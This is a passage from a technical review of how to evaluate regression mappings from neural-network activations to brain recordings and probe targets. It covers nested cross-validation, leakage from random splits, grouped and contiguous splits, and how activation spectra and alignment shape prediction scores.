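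Computing the scaling or the principal components on all the data usually does limited harm, because those steps ignore the target. Steps that use the target do much more harm. For example, if a researcher uses all the examples, including the test examples, to select the 50 units that correlate best with the target, even a target of pure noise will seem predictable.

A nested score measures the whole procedure, including the search, not any single λ. The search may select different penalties or layers in different outer folds. To get one final mapping, a researcher can rerun the search on all the examples and refit. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* took the median of the five chosen penalties, which were all the same, and refitted the regression on all 500 concepts. The $R^2$ of 0.444 comes from the outer folds, so it estimates how well this procedure predicts new concepts after training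 on 400.

### How much nesting changes

Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026), in *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, report results with and without nesting. They used ridge regression to predict people's cognitive scores from the correlations between the activity of different brain regions. They tested four cases, combining two datasets, AOMIC (876 people) and HCP (955 people), with two atlases that divide the brain into regions, AAL and Schaefer. Their main method first uses Tucker decomposition to compress the activity of about 400 regions into fewer components. They always chose the penalty on inner folds, but at first they picked the number of components by trying many values and reporting the best score.

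When they moved this choice into the inner folds as well, the correlation with the true cognitive scores fell by 2 to 6 per cent. It went from 0.368 to 0.346 in the worst case and from 0.571 to 0.558 in the best. The method still beat the uncompressed correlations in all four cases. Compression by principal components fared worse:

| Data and atlas | No compression | PCA, best of many | PCA, nested |
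|---|---|---|---|
| AOMIC, Schaefer | 0.346 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| HCP, AAL | 0.393 | 0.418 | 0.406 |
| HCP, Schaefer | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.540 |

PCA's apparent advantage disappeared in two of these three cases and halved in the third. In the fourth case, PCA had no advantage even before nesting. A loss of a few per cent can therefore reverse a comparison between methods that score almost equally.

Selection bias does not account for all of the drop. Marraffini and colleagues note that selection on the inner folds sometimes gave a poor number of components, and that the search covered only ten values, fewer than the original sweep. The nested score should reflect poor choices, since they are part of the procedure, but a coarser grid makes the two scores less comparable. The ten values also included 167 and 333, the numbers that scored best in the original sweep on the HCP data. If they were included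 because of that result, the nested scores are still slightly inflated.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers, using language-model activations compressed by partial least squares. It concluded that choosing the number of components had not inflated its results. The probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. When nested cross-validation chose among ten candidate numbers of components, the AUC was 0.905 for Qwen2-7B and 0.788 for GPT-2-Large. With the number fixed at eight, it was 0.910 and 0.761.

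This comparison cannot reveal much selection bias, because the number of components was fixed at eight, not chosen by a search. The nested score should be compared with the best score that a search without nesting would have reported. Cho and colleagues also give scores for five components, which were 0.916 for Qwen2-7B and 0.786 for GPT-2-Large. The nested score is 0.011 lower than this for Qwen2-7B and practically the same for GPT-2-Large. The bias does seem small here, but the fixed setting scored below the nested one on GPT-2-Large only because eight components was a poor choice for that network.

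### Fixing the penalty in advance

A researcher can avoid the search by fixing the penalty before seeing any test results. Kong and Li (2026) did this in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, using λ = 100. They tested whether a language model's activations distinguish evidence that bears on a causal question from evidence that bears on a different one. They trained probes on 144 prompts outside their benchmark, which has 49 pairs of prompts that give the same evidence but ask different questions. A probe recovers a pair only if it classifies both prompts correctly.

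As a check, they also chose the penalty by cross-validation on those 144 prompts. The numbers of recovered pairs were:

| Network | λ = 100 | λ chosen by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 18 |

Selection bias doesn't inflate the scores in either column, because the benchmark wasn't used to choose the penalties. But a penalty fixed in advance can still favour one network over another. Qwen3 ties with Qwen2.5 at the fixed penalty and recovers nine more pairs when each network gets its own penalty.

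A fixed penalty can also lower accuracy generally. Gao and colleagues compared tuned and fixed penalties for six language models and six sets of labelled sentences. Tuning raised the average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points across all layers, and by 3.1 points at the layer that did best on the validation data. They scored both versions on separate test data, so the search did not inflate this gain.

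### Choosing the layer

Choosing the layer requires as much care as choosing the penalty, and the calculation with pure noise suggests that it often requires more. Kong and Li fixed the layer in advance, at the second-to-last block of each network. Gao and colleagues chose the layer with the best validation accuracy and reported its accuracy on the test data, which averaged 86.6 per cent, compared with 81.9 per cent over all layers. They did not use the test data to choose the layer, so the higher figure is a fair estimate for a procedure that picks a layer.

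In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) predicted fMRI responses to an audiobook from the 32 layers of the language model OLMo-2 7B. The recording has nine runs, and they tested each regression on a run left out of the fit. They chose the penalty using only the training runs but, by their description, did not choose the layer that way. Each voxel's score was the highest correlation that any layer achieved. Choosing the layer by the same correlations that serve as the score inflates the score, and averaging over voxels does not remove the inflation.

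This may matter little for their conclusion that the left hemisphere becomes easier to predict than the right as the language model learns grammar. Both hemispheres benefit from the same choice among 32 layers, so much of the bias should cancel in the difference between them. The analysis also included only the quarter of voxels with the most similar responses across participants, which limits the noise. The bias might not cancel fully if one hemisphere is noisier or its scores vary more between layers. The correlations themselves are probably somewhat too high as measures of accuracy.

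Selecting the best score can also bias a comparison against a study's own conclusion. Marraffini and colleagues argue that large networks pretrained on brain recordings predict cognition less well than simple correlations between brain regions. For two of the three families of networks, they tried several ways of reading out the activations and reported the best one. This favoured the networks, but they still predicted cognition less well, which strengthens the argument.

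*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used layer 37 because the language model most often detected and named injected concepts at that layer, so the regression's score did not determine the choice. Cho and colleagues list the best layer for each of 11 language models, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.97. They state that the inner folds of their nested cross-validation chose both the layer and the number of components, but they mention only the number of components in the detailed protocol.

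Plotting the score at every layer avoids the need to select one, and is often more informative than reporting the maximum alone. To report the peak accuracy as well, the researcher can choose the layer using the inner folds and report its score on the outer folds.

### How uncertain is the score?

A natural estimate of the standard error is the standard deviation of the fold scores divided by the square root of the number of folds. This is usually too small because the fold scores are not independent. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples, and each test fold is also in the training data for the other four. Cao and Stringer recount that Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of the variance.

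Repeating cross-validation with new random folds produces more scores but no new data. Marraffini and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation 20 times, which gave 200 scores per method with a typical standard deviation of 0.09. Treating the scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.006. To compare methods, they used Nadeau and Bengio's corrected test, which replaces the factor 1/200 in the variance of the mean with 1/200 + 1/9, where 1/9 is the ratio of test to training examples. For a single mean, this correction would make the standard error about five times as large, at 0.031.

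Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani proposed an interval for the prediction error in 2024. They also called their method nested cross-validation, but it keeps the penalty fixed and uses the inner folds to find out how far off cross-validation tends to be. For each outer fold *j*, it runs cross-validation on the other folds to get an estimated error $\hat E_j$. It then trains a regression on those same folds and measures its error $\hat e_j$ on fold *j*. The two differ partly because the estimate is wrong and partly because fold *j* is a small sample. The method subtracts the second part and averages over the *K* folds:

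$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j\left[(\hat E_j-\hat e_j)^2-\frac{\hat v_j}{n_j}\right],$$

where $n_j$ is the number of examples in the fold and $\hat v_j$ is the variance of their squared errors. The square root of this average serves as the standard error of the interval, after a correction for the smaller training sets.

Bates and colleagues suggest repeating this with 200 random divisions, which takes 3,000 regressions per penalty with five folds. Cao and Stringer need only one regression per penalty, because the method uses only the errors from leaving out single folds and pairs of folds, and the formula with $(I-H_{FF})^{-1}$ gives both from the full fit. If the number of folds grows with the number of examples, the saving in computation is proportional to *n*. With only a few folds, inverting the large blocks can take longer than refitting, so Cao and Stringer derive the number of folds above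 which the shortcut takes less computation.

The shortcut covers ridge regression and other methods whose predictions are a fixed matrix times the targets, with squared error as the measure. It assumes a penalty fixed in advance. An interval computed at a penalty chosen by searching the same data does not account for that search.

The intervals also help show how well the data determine the penalty. Cao and Stringer simulated 100 examples and found that the estimated error was nearly the same over a wide range of small penalties, with large uncertainty at each, and rose clearly only when the penalty was too large. When the curve is this flat, the best λ may vary widely between folds without much effect on the predictions, and its exact value has little meaning.

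### When a single split is enough

A single split into training, validation and test data is enough if the test set is large enough to detect the differences of interest and enough examples remain for training. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about one over the square root of the number of test examples. A fifth of Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places would give a standard error of 0.011. A fifth of the 384 sentences in the fMRI experiment would give 0.11, which is too large to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.3. Nested cross-validation uses all 384 sentences for testing, so it is worth the extra work in that experiment.

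Gao and colleagues repeated their split of 64, 16 and 20 per cent with five random seeds and averaged the results, which makes them less dependent on any single split. A separate test set also makes uncertainty easier to estimate, because the researcher can resample the test items without refitting the model. Kong and Li resampled whole pairs of prompts. For Qwen2.5, which recovered 43 per cent of the pairs, the 95 per cent interval ran from 31 to 57 per cent. This interval applies to the mapping they trained and excludes the variation from using a different training set.

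A test set remains a fair measure only if its scores do not influence the analysis. If a researcher sees a disappointing test score, switches to another layer and tests again, the test set has become validation data, and the researcher needs new examples to compute the final score.

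## What if the held-out items resemble the training items?

Nested cross-validation keeps the test examples out of the fit and every choice, but it doesn't make them independent of the training examples. Suppose a participant reads four sentences about beekeeping, and a random split puts three in the training data and the fourth in the test data. Blood oxygen drifts slowly, so a voxel's responses to all four may be a little high for reasons unrelated to the text. A regression whose features identify the passage a sentence belongs to can then predict the fourth response from the average of the other three.

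Even a small drift can matter. Suppose that a voxel does not respond to language at all, that drift shared within each passage makes up a share *q* of its variance, and that the rest is independent noise. Give the regression one column per passage, containing 1 for that passage's sentences and 0 for all others. With the best penalty, the expected $R^2$ on the fourth sentence is

$$\frac{3q^2}{1+2q}.$$

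The expected score is 0.086 if drift makes up 20 per cent of the variance, and 0.030 if it makes up 11 per cent. The lower score is about what GPT2-XL achieved when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages. If the split holds out all four sentences of a passage, the expected score is zero because the training data contain nothing about that passage's drift.

A network has no such columns, but its activations for sentences on one topic tend to be similar. They are even more similar if the network reads the earlier sentences as context, as GPT2-XL did. Ridge predictions depend on the activations only through dot products between examples. If a held-out sentence has large dot products with sentences from its own passage and small ones with all others, its prediction depends mainly on that passage's responses. A random split almost always leaves other sentences from a test sentence's passage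 in the training data. When 48 of 384 sentences are in the test fold, only about one test sentence in 570 has none.

Randomly splitting places into training and test sets raises a similar problem, because most test cities are close to cities in the training set. Holding out whole countries or continents is the equivalent of holding out whole passages.

Related examples also distort the choice of penalty. In the drift example, when the inner folds split passages, the search selects a λ of 4 at a *q* of 0.2, because weights that identify the passage improve the validation score. On new passages, such weights can only add noise. A real layer also has directions that carry meaning, so the search selects an intermediate penalty that is too weak for new passages. If only the inner folds split passages, the outer score is a valid measure of prediction on new passages but is lower than it could be.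 If the outer folds split them too, the score is inflated.

According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), Hart and Wehrly proved in 1986 that cross-validation overfits when used to choose the amount of smoothing for positively correlated data. In *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) show that generalised cross-validation for ridge regression misjudges the error when examples are correlated, and can select the wrong λ. They use the correlations between examples to derive a correction that works if the noise is correlated over time in the same way as the activations. If it isn't, no correction of this kind works without knowing the noise level.

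### A baseline made of passage boundaries

Feghhi and colleagues showed how much this matters for language models. They reanalysed the three datasets from the 2021 study by Schrimpf's group, which had used random splits:

| Dataset | Recording | Material | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | fMRI | Short written passages | 384 and 243 sentences, in two experiments |
| Fedorenko | Electrodes on the brain (ECoG) | 52 separate sentences of eight words | 416 words |
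| Blank | fMRI | Eight spoken stories | 1,317 scans, two seconds apart |

On the Pereira data, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted brain responses best with random splits, but the middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. Across all layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second, so leakage had not simply raised every score by the same amount. Anyone who used random splits to find the layer closest to the brain would probably have picked one of the worst at predicting responses to held-out passages.

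To find out what could score well on the random splits, they built the baseline without language, the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). It starts with one column per sentence, holding a 1 for that sentence and 0 for the rest, and then smooths the values within each passage. The second sentence of a passage, for example, has its largest value in its own column, smaller values in the columns of the passage's other three sentences, and zeros in the remaining 380. The dot product of two sentences' feature vectors is therefore positive if they come from the same passage and zero otherwise.

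With random splits, OASM beat GPT2-XL in both experiments. It accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7 per cent in the second. Adding GPT2-XL to OASM raised OASM's score by only 15 per cent in the first and 38 per cent in the second.

These percentages do not measure how much of GPT2-XL's score was an artefact. Sentences in one passage share a topic as well as any drift, so OASM may capture some real response to content, and a random split cannot separate that response from drift. Feghhi and colleagues also tried 50 amounts of smoothing and used the one that scored best. This favours OASM a little, but choosing the best of GPT2-XL's layers favours GPT2-XL in the same way.

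The damage was smaller in the Fedorenko data. OASM scored 92 per cent as high as GPT2-XL there and accounted for 57 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained. The layer scores from the two kinds of split correlated at 0.62. Feghhi and colleagues suggest that electrode recordings are less correlated over time than fMRI. In the Blank data, where scans are only two seconds apart, OASM's $R^2$ was 104 times GPT2-XL's. With whole stories held out, GPT2-XL predicted none of the 60 brain regions significantly better than the mean after correction for multiple tests.

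### What predicts new passages

Holding out whole passages removed OASM's advantage, but GPT2-XL's remaining score could still have simpler explanations. Schrimpf's group had found that untrained networks with random weights also predict brain responses, and suggested that the transformer architecture itself makes the networks' computations more like the brain's. But in the Pereira data, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98 per cent of the untrained GPT2-XL's score in one experiment and all of it in the other.

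An untrained network can encode both sentence length and position in the passage. A nonlinear step in its first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs that are positive on average, so their sum over a sentence grows with the number of words. The network also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text. Even when these vectors are random, sentences at the same place in different passages receive similar ones.

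For the trained network, Feghhi and colleagues added features from the simplest to the most complex. Each row below gives the $R^2$ of the best combination that includes the newest features:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
| Plus context-free word vectors | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| Plus word senses and syntax | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
| Plus GPT2-XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |
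| GPT2-XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |

The best combination of sentence length, position and word vectors for each voxel accounted for 81 and 90 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained. Sentence length is a nuisance variable, but word vectors represent what words mean, so the results are compatible with voxels that respond to meaning. However, these data give little evidence that the voxels respond to what GPT2-XL computes by combining words in context.

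### Which findings survived

The same group published a larger study as a preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, in 2025 and in a journal in April 2026. Hadidi and colleagues tested 45 models on the three datasets, 36 of them from the 2021 study. They also compared three ways of turning the activations for many tokens into one row of $X$: taking the last token, averaging over tokens and summing over tokens.

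| Result reported in 2021 | Result with whole passages, sentences or stories held out |
|---|---|
| Transformers that read left to right predict best | No consistent advantage over transformers that read in both directions, or over recurrent networks |
| Models rank similarly on all three datasets | Among language models, a significant correlation in one of nine comparisons |
| Better next-word predictors score higher | No significant correlation among language models |
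| Context-free word vectors score below language models | Confirmed on all three datasets |

In the second and third rows, the correlations became significant when Hadidi and colleagues included the context-free word vectors, which score poorly on everything. A few outlying points can produce a correlation even when there is no trend among the language models.

The confirmed gap between language models and context-free word vectors might not reflect an understanding of context, because language models encode position and the word vectors do not. A baseline of position and word rate (the number of words per example) matched the word vectors on the Pereira dataset, rivalled language models on Fedorenko and beat them on Blank. Adding GPT2-XL to the best simple baseline for each dataset significantly improved predictions in about 3.4 per cent of Pereira voxels, 4.7 per cent of Fedorenko electrodes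 and none of the Blank regions.

Even with proper splits, the results depended on how activations were extracted. On the Pereira data, Hadidi and colleagues compared each left-to-right transformer with each transformer that reads in both directions. The left-to-right model scored significantly higher in 51 per cent of comparisons when activations came from the last token, but in fewer than 10 per cent when they were averaged or summed across tokens. The 2021 study had used only the last token, so its ranking could have been wrong even without leakage.

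These findings apply to three datasets, and most studies in the field do not split their data randomly. Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that used random splits, only one of which clearly reported doing so. They also reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets, and one of these had random splits.

Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agreed with the criticism of random splits but warned that readers might take it as a judgement of the whole field. He noted that other groups had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in much larger samples, including one with 100 people in fMRI and 95 in MEG. The three datasets have only five to ten participants each, and two of them use short or isolated sentences. The published version accepts this point and describes the evidence from elsewhere as mixed but leaning positive. It also standardises the activations using only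 the training data, whereas the preprint used all the data.

Some doubts remain about the negative results. With so few examples, overfitting may lower the scores of large networks more than those of simple baselines. The analysis also covers only voxels that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords, and Nastase suspects that position and word rate may predict unusually well in those voxels. Hadidi and colleagues chose the best layer using the test data, as the 2021 study had, but report nearly identical results when they used validation data instead.

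### Grouped and contiguous splits

Grouped splitting keeps all related examples on the same side of the split. For continuous recordings, contiguous splitting does this by holding out unbroken stretches of time. Both the inner and outer folds need to be split this way.

For the first Pereira experiment, which has four passages on each of 24 topics, Feghhi and colleagues made eight outer folds, each with 12 passages (48 sentences). Every test fold took one passage from each of 12 topics, so the training data always contained other passages on the same topics. They divided the remaining 84 passages into seven inner folds in the same way. This design answers Kauf and colleagues' argument that random splits are better because they give the training data better coverage of meanings. The score therefore measures generalisation to new passages on familiar topics. Testing generalisation to new topics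 would require holding out all four passages on a topic.

Grouped splits don't necessarily reduce the number of training sentences, but they make the training data less varied, because the regression is fitted without any data from the held-out groups. Errors on sentences from the same passage are correlated, so 384 sentences provide fewer than 384 independent tests, and in the worst case only 96, one per passage. Hadidi and colleagues checked their significance tests by averaging the squared errors within each passage, and within 20-second blocks for the stories, which reduced 1,317 scans to 138 blocks. A dataset of eight stories allows at most eight outer folds, and one unusual story can noticeably change the average.

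Long recordings often have no natural groups to split by, and a contiguous split then leaves related examples on either side of each boundary. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for encoding models, compared three kinds of split on two other fMRI datasets. Random splits gave substantially higher correlations than contiguous ones, and removing the examples next to each boundary lowered the correlations further.

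The theory of Atanasov and colleagues gives an idea of how wide such a gap should be. Suppose that the correlation between examples a time τ apart is $e^{-\tau/\xi}$, for both activations and noise, where ξ is the correlation time. The error on a test example at a distance τ after the training data is then approximately

$$\left(1-e^{-2\tau/\xi}\right)$$

times the error on data far from the training set. At a distance of half the correlation time, the measured error is 37 per cent too low. At one correlation time it is 14 per cent too low, and at one and a half it is 5 per cent too low. With a correlation time of six seconds, a gap of nine seconds would therefore be enough for most purposes. The blood response and any delayed copies of the features also carry information across the boundary for several seconds, so fMRI studies may need a wider gap.

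Wider gaps discard more data, especially with short blocks. One task in *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of recordings from mouse neurons, uses five-minute blocks separated by 20 seconds, which discards about 6 per cent of the recording. The same gaps between one-minute blocks would discard 25 per cent. Longer blocks leak less, but they make prediction harder because the recording may have changed by the time the test block begins. *BrainWideBench* alternates training and test blocks throughout each session to make the scores more stable. If the aim is to predict a later session, training on the first part and testing on the last is more realistic.

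If the network reads a whole story, its activations at the start of a test block depend partly on text from the preceding training block, so information leaks across the boundary. Nastase suggests resetting the context at each boundary or testing on a separate story. To check for remaining leakage, researchers can replace the activations with random features that vary equally slowly. If these features reliably predict the test blocks, the score cannot all come from language. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) includes this control, along with blocked splits and a penalty chosen only on training data.

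### Confounds that every group shares

Splitting the data by group cannot remove a confound present in every group. Every passage has a first sentence, so a regression can learn from the training passages that a voxel responds more strongly to opening sentences, and correctly predict the same response in new passages. Hadidi and colleagues report that Antonello and colleagues found a similar effect in the first 100 seconds of stories and removed that part from their test data.

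Removing position could also remove part of the response to language. In the Fedorenko recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and the researchers who collected the data interpreted this as the brain building up the meaning of the sentence. A feature that contains only word position accounts for 82 per cent of what GPT2-XL explains in these recordings, but position and accumulated meaning rise together in every sentence. Separating them would require other stimuli, such as word lists of the same length that do not build up a meaning.

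Relations between neighbouring words are another example, since they occur throughout a story. Azizpour and colleagues could predict brain activity up to a second before each word of an audiobook began, using GPT-2's activations for that word. Listeners may anticipate the word, or GPT-2's activations for it may contain information about the words before it, which the listener has already heard. Schönmann and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they predicted the sound of the speech instead of brain activity, so the pattern can occur without a listener anticipating words.

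Azizpour and colleagues removed the influence of the previous eight words from each word's activations, but the activations still predicted brain activity from before the word began. They then took the mapping fitted to brain activity 300 milliseconds after a word began and applied it to the earlier activity. It predicted activity in at most the last 400 milliseconds before the word. They concluded that most of the early activity does not represent the coming word in the way that later activity does. They could not have reached this conclusion by changing only the split between training and held-out items.

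## Why can two networks with the same information score differently?

Even when the test items are properly new, a regression cannot use all of a network's information equally well. Ridge regression needs few examples to learn the weights along high-variance directions in the activations and many to learn those along low-variance directions. The score therefore depends on whether the activations contain the information, whether the target depends on high- or low-variance directions, and how many training examples there are.

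Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated directions, and a place's latitude depends on only one of them, without noise. With more than 1,000 training places, least squares would predict latitude perfectly, whatever the variance along that direction. With 200 places and no penalty, the expected held-out $R^2$ is 0.90 if the latitude direction has ten times the variance of the others, 0.20 if it has the same variance, and −0.19 if it has a tenth. A well-chosen penalty would raise the last score only to about zero. All three layers contain the same information, because multiplying one direction by a constant turns any of them into any other.

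Trained networks differ in this way. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks trained to answer two questions about 32 binary inputs. The easy question was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks answered both perfectly on new inputs, and a linear readout could recover both answers from the last hidden layer. But the easy answer explained over 50 per cent of that layer's variance and the hard answer only about 5 per cent. This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. A researcher with few examples could decode the easy answer well and the hard one badly, and wrongly conclude that the network had not learned the hard one.

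### The error along each direction

Canatar and colleagues use a formula from statistical physics that separates these influences. It gives the expected prediction error as a share of the target's variance, so for a target with mean zero, $R^2$ is one minus the error:

$$E(p)=\sum_i W_i\,E_i(p), \qquad E_i(p)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{p\,e_i+\kappa}\right)^2.$$

The symbols are:

- $p$ is the number of training examples.
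- $e_i$ is the variance of the activations along principal direction *i*.
- $W_i$ is the share of the target's variance that follows direction *i*. These shares, called alignment coefficients, sum to 1.
- $E_i(p)$ is the error per unit of target variance along direction *i*.
- $\kappa$ is the effective penalty, which solves $\kappa=\lambda+\kappa\sum_i e_i/(p\,e_i+\kappa)$.
- $\gamma$ is $\frac1p\sum_i\big(p\,e_i/(p\,e_i+\kappa)\big)^2$, a number between 0 and 1.

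The fraction in large brackets is one minus a shrinkage factor, with $p\,e_i$ as the squared singular value and κ as the penalty. κ is larger than λ because of the hidden shrinkage described earlier, and it stays above zero even when λ is zero if there are more directions than examples. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the same for every direction, appears because any part of the target that the regression has not learned acts as noise when it estimates the other weights.

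With no examples, every $E_i$ is 1. For any number of examples above zero, $E_i$ is smaller for directions with larger variance, and a direction with no variance is never learned. A network can therefore have a low error because its spectrum makes many directions easy to learn, or because the target lies mostly along the few directions that are easy to learn.

The spectrum also depends on the stimuli. For one version of ResNet50, an image-recognition network, Canatar and colleagues found that the variances fell off more slowly in early layers than in late ones for images of textures, but faster for pictures of objects. The same layer can therefore have a different set of $E_i$ in experiments with different images, regardless of the brain recordings.

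### A ranking that reverses with more data

In a hypothetical example with a noiseless target, network A has 1,000 directions with equal variance, and the target is spread evenly over all of them. Network B has only 50 directions, also with equal variance, which hold 70 per cent of the target. The other 30 per cent is missing from network B's activations.

Without a penalty, the equation for network A gives $\kappa=(1000-p)\,e$, where *e* is the variance of each direction, and $\gamma=p/1000$. Its error is therefore

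$$1-\frac{p}{1000}$$

for up to 1,000 examples. For network B, κ falls to zero once *p* exceeds 50, so the regression learns the available 70 per cent exactly. The missing 30 per cent acts as noise, and with $\gamma=50/p$ the error is

$$\frac{0.3}{1-50/p}.$$

| Training examples | Network A | Network B, no penalty | Network B, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.94 | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
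| 500 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Network B has half the error of network A at 200 examples, but more than three times its error at 900. The two errors are equal near *p* = 676. A researcher with 200 stimuli would call network B the better model of the target, even though network A contains all of the target and network B does not.

Tuning the penalty has a limited effect on this. For network A, the best penalty is zero because there is no noise and every direction matters equally. For network B, a positive penalty removes the error peak near 50 examples, which greatly reduces the error at 60 examples but barely changes it at 500. The lines still cross near *p* = 677. Tuning makes the comparison fair at a given sample size, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples network A needs.

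Noise in the responses increases the number of examples network A needs to overtake network B. Suppose the responses also contain measurement noise with the same variance as the predictable part. With the best penalty for each network, the error in the predictable part at 900 examples is 0.65 for network A and 0.37 for network B. Network A overtakes network B only at about 2,770 examples, because it has 1,000 weights to estimate from noisy data. In an experiment with 900 stimuli, network A could therefore score higher for a voxel with little noise and network B for a noisy one.

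Canatar and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in real recordings. They compared how well several layers of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area that responds to objects. Of these layers, one of the last had the lowest error with few training images and the highest with many. Any claim that this layer matches IT best or worst must therefore state the number of training images.

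### Tests on 32 vision networks

To test the formula, Canatar and colleagues used their 516 layers to predict recordings from four areas of the monkey visual system. The stimuli were the textures for V1 and V2, the earliest cortical areas, and the pictures of objects for V4 and IT. They averaged the measured errors over five random training sets and compared them with those calculated from the formula. The $R^2$ between the two was 0.97 for both V4 and IT, and 0.9 for both V1 and V2.

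The agreement worsened when they trained on more than their usual 60 per cent of the images. They attribute this mainly to the smallest variances, which a finite set of images tends to underestimate. The calculation also takes $e_i$ and $W_i$ from all the images and their responses, so it can only explain a score after the fact.

By definition, the reported error covers every image, including the training images. With almost no penalty, a regression on a layer with more units than images fits the training responses exactly, so the error on the remaining 40 per cent of images would be about 2.5 times the reported figure. This should hardly affect comparisons between layers, because nearly all have far more units than there are images.

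The formula makes it possible to ask whether a network scores well because of its spectrum or its alignment with the brain. Canatar and colleagues took the variances $e_i$ from one network, paired them with the alignment coefficients $W_i$ from another, and calculated the error of this hypothetical combination:

| What they swapped | Brain area | What lowered the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and random ResNet50 | IT | Alignment of the trained network |
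| Early and late layers of each network | V1 | Spectrum of the early layer |
| Early and late layers of each network | IT | Alignment of the late layer |
| Standard and adversarially trained ResNet50 | V1 | Alignment of the adversarially trained network |

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small image changes designed to mislead it. The choice of spectrum also affected the V1 error in the late layers of ResNet50.

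The comparison between trained and random networks is the most informative. The trained network scored better for IT mainly because training had turned its main directions towards those that the neurons respond to. Exchanging the two networks' alignments changed the error a good deal, while exchanging their spectra hardly changed it, even though the random network's spectrum fell off much faster. In V1, training made little difference to the score.

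All of these main results use the near-zero penalty mentioned earlier. Canatar and colleagues justify it by noting that a steep spectrum already acts like a penalty, and they leave tuning the penalty for each layer to future work. Their ranking of layers was similar to that of Brain-Score, a public benchmark that uses partial least squares, so the ranking does not depend entirely on the near-zero penalty. However, their theory as applied assumes that neural responses have no noise, and real responses do. When there are more directions than examples, noise harms an unpenalised regression more if the spectrum is steep than if it is flat. Tuned penalties would reduce that harm, so they could change how much the spectrum matters relative to alignment.

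### Equal scores, different errors

Networks with the same total error can differ in where the error lies. Canatar and colleagues summarise the contributions $W_iE_i$ with two numbers, a radius *R* and a dimension *D*:

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i (W_iE_i)^2}, \qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i W_iE_i\right)^2}{\sum_i (W_iE_i)^2}, \qquad E=R\sqrt{D}.$$

An error of 0.4 that comes from a single direction has a radius of 0.4 and a dimension of 1. If 100 directions contribute 0.004 each, the total error is the same, but the radius is 0.04 and the dimension is 100. In V2, V4 and IT, adversarial training concentrated the error in fewer directions but left the total about the same, so the score alone would not have shown the change.

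A mapping can also score well despite large errors in its weights. An error of 1 in a weight adds 1 to the expected squared error along a direction with variance 1, but only 0.01 along a direction with variance 0.01. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why some networks predict neurons well but fail when researchers use them to design images that should drive those neurons. Prediction depends on how the weights combine with natural images, whereas design moves an image along the weights. Fine, high-frequency detail has little variance in natural images, so the regression barely constrains its weights, and the designed images can fill up with detail that has no effect on the neuron.

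### Do high-dimensional networks predict the brain better?

In the example without noise, network A has an effective dimensionality of 1,000 and network B has one of 50. Which network scores higher depends on the number of examples, so the formula gives no reason to expect that higher effective dimensionality always helps. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether it helps in practice.

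Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) argue in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* that a network with one main direction can predict at most one dimension of the brain's response, and only if that direction happens to be the right one. A network with many directions is more likely to include some that matter, even if most do not, and the regression can then pick out the useful ones.

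One study compared 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. It measured each layer's effective dimensionality on 10,000 photographs, then reduced every layer to 1,000 principal components and used partial least squares to predict recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted IT better. The trend also appeared among networks compared at the same layer, which rules out depth and number of units as explanations. It held separately for untrained networks, networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. A similar trend appeared in human fMRI data, but not in monkey V1.

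The raw number of units predicts a network's score much less well. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) also reduced every layer to 1,000 components and found a correlation of 0.46 between the number of features and the score for V4, but none for IT.

Canatar and colleagues used the same IT recordings and found no strong relation between effective dimensionality and error in any of the four areas. Much of the disagreement arises because Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each filter's output over all image positions before measuring effective dimensionality, whereas Canatar and colleagues kept every position. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged because they wanted to know how many kinds of feature a network detects, wherever they occur. When Canatar and colleagues averaged too, a fairly strong relation appeared in IT, but the errors were generally higher,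 so averaging had discarded activity that helps to predict neurons. For this check they also gave each layer the penalty with the lowest error, after finding that the near-zero penalty produced some extreme errors.

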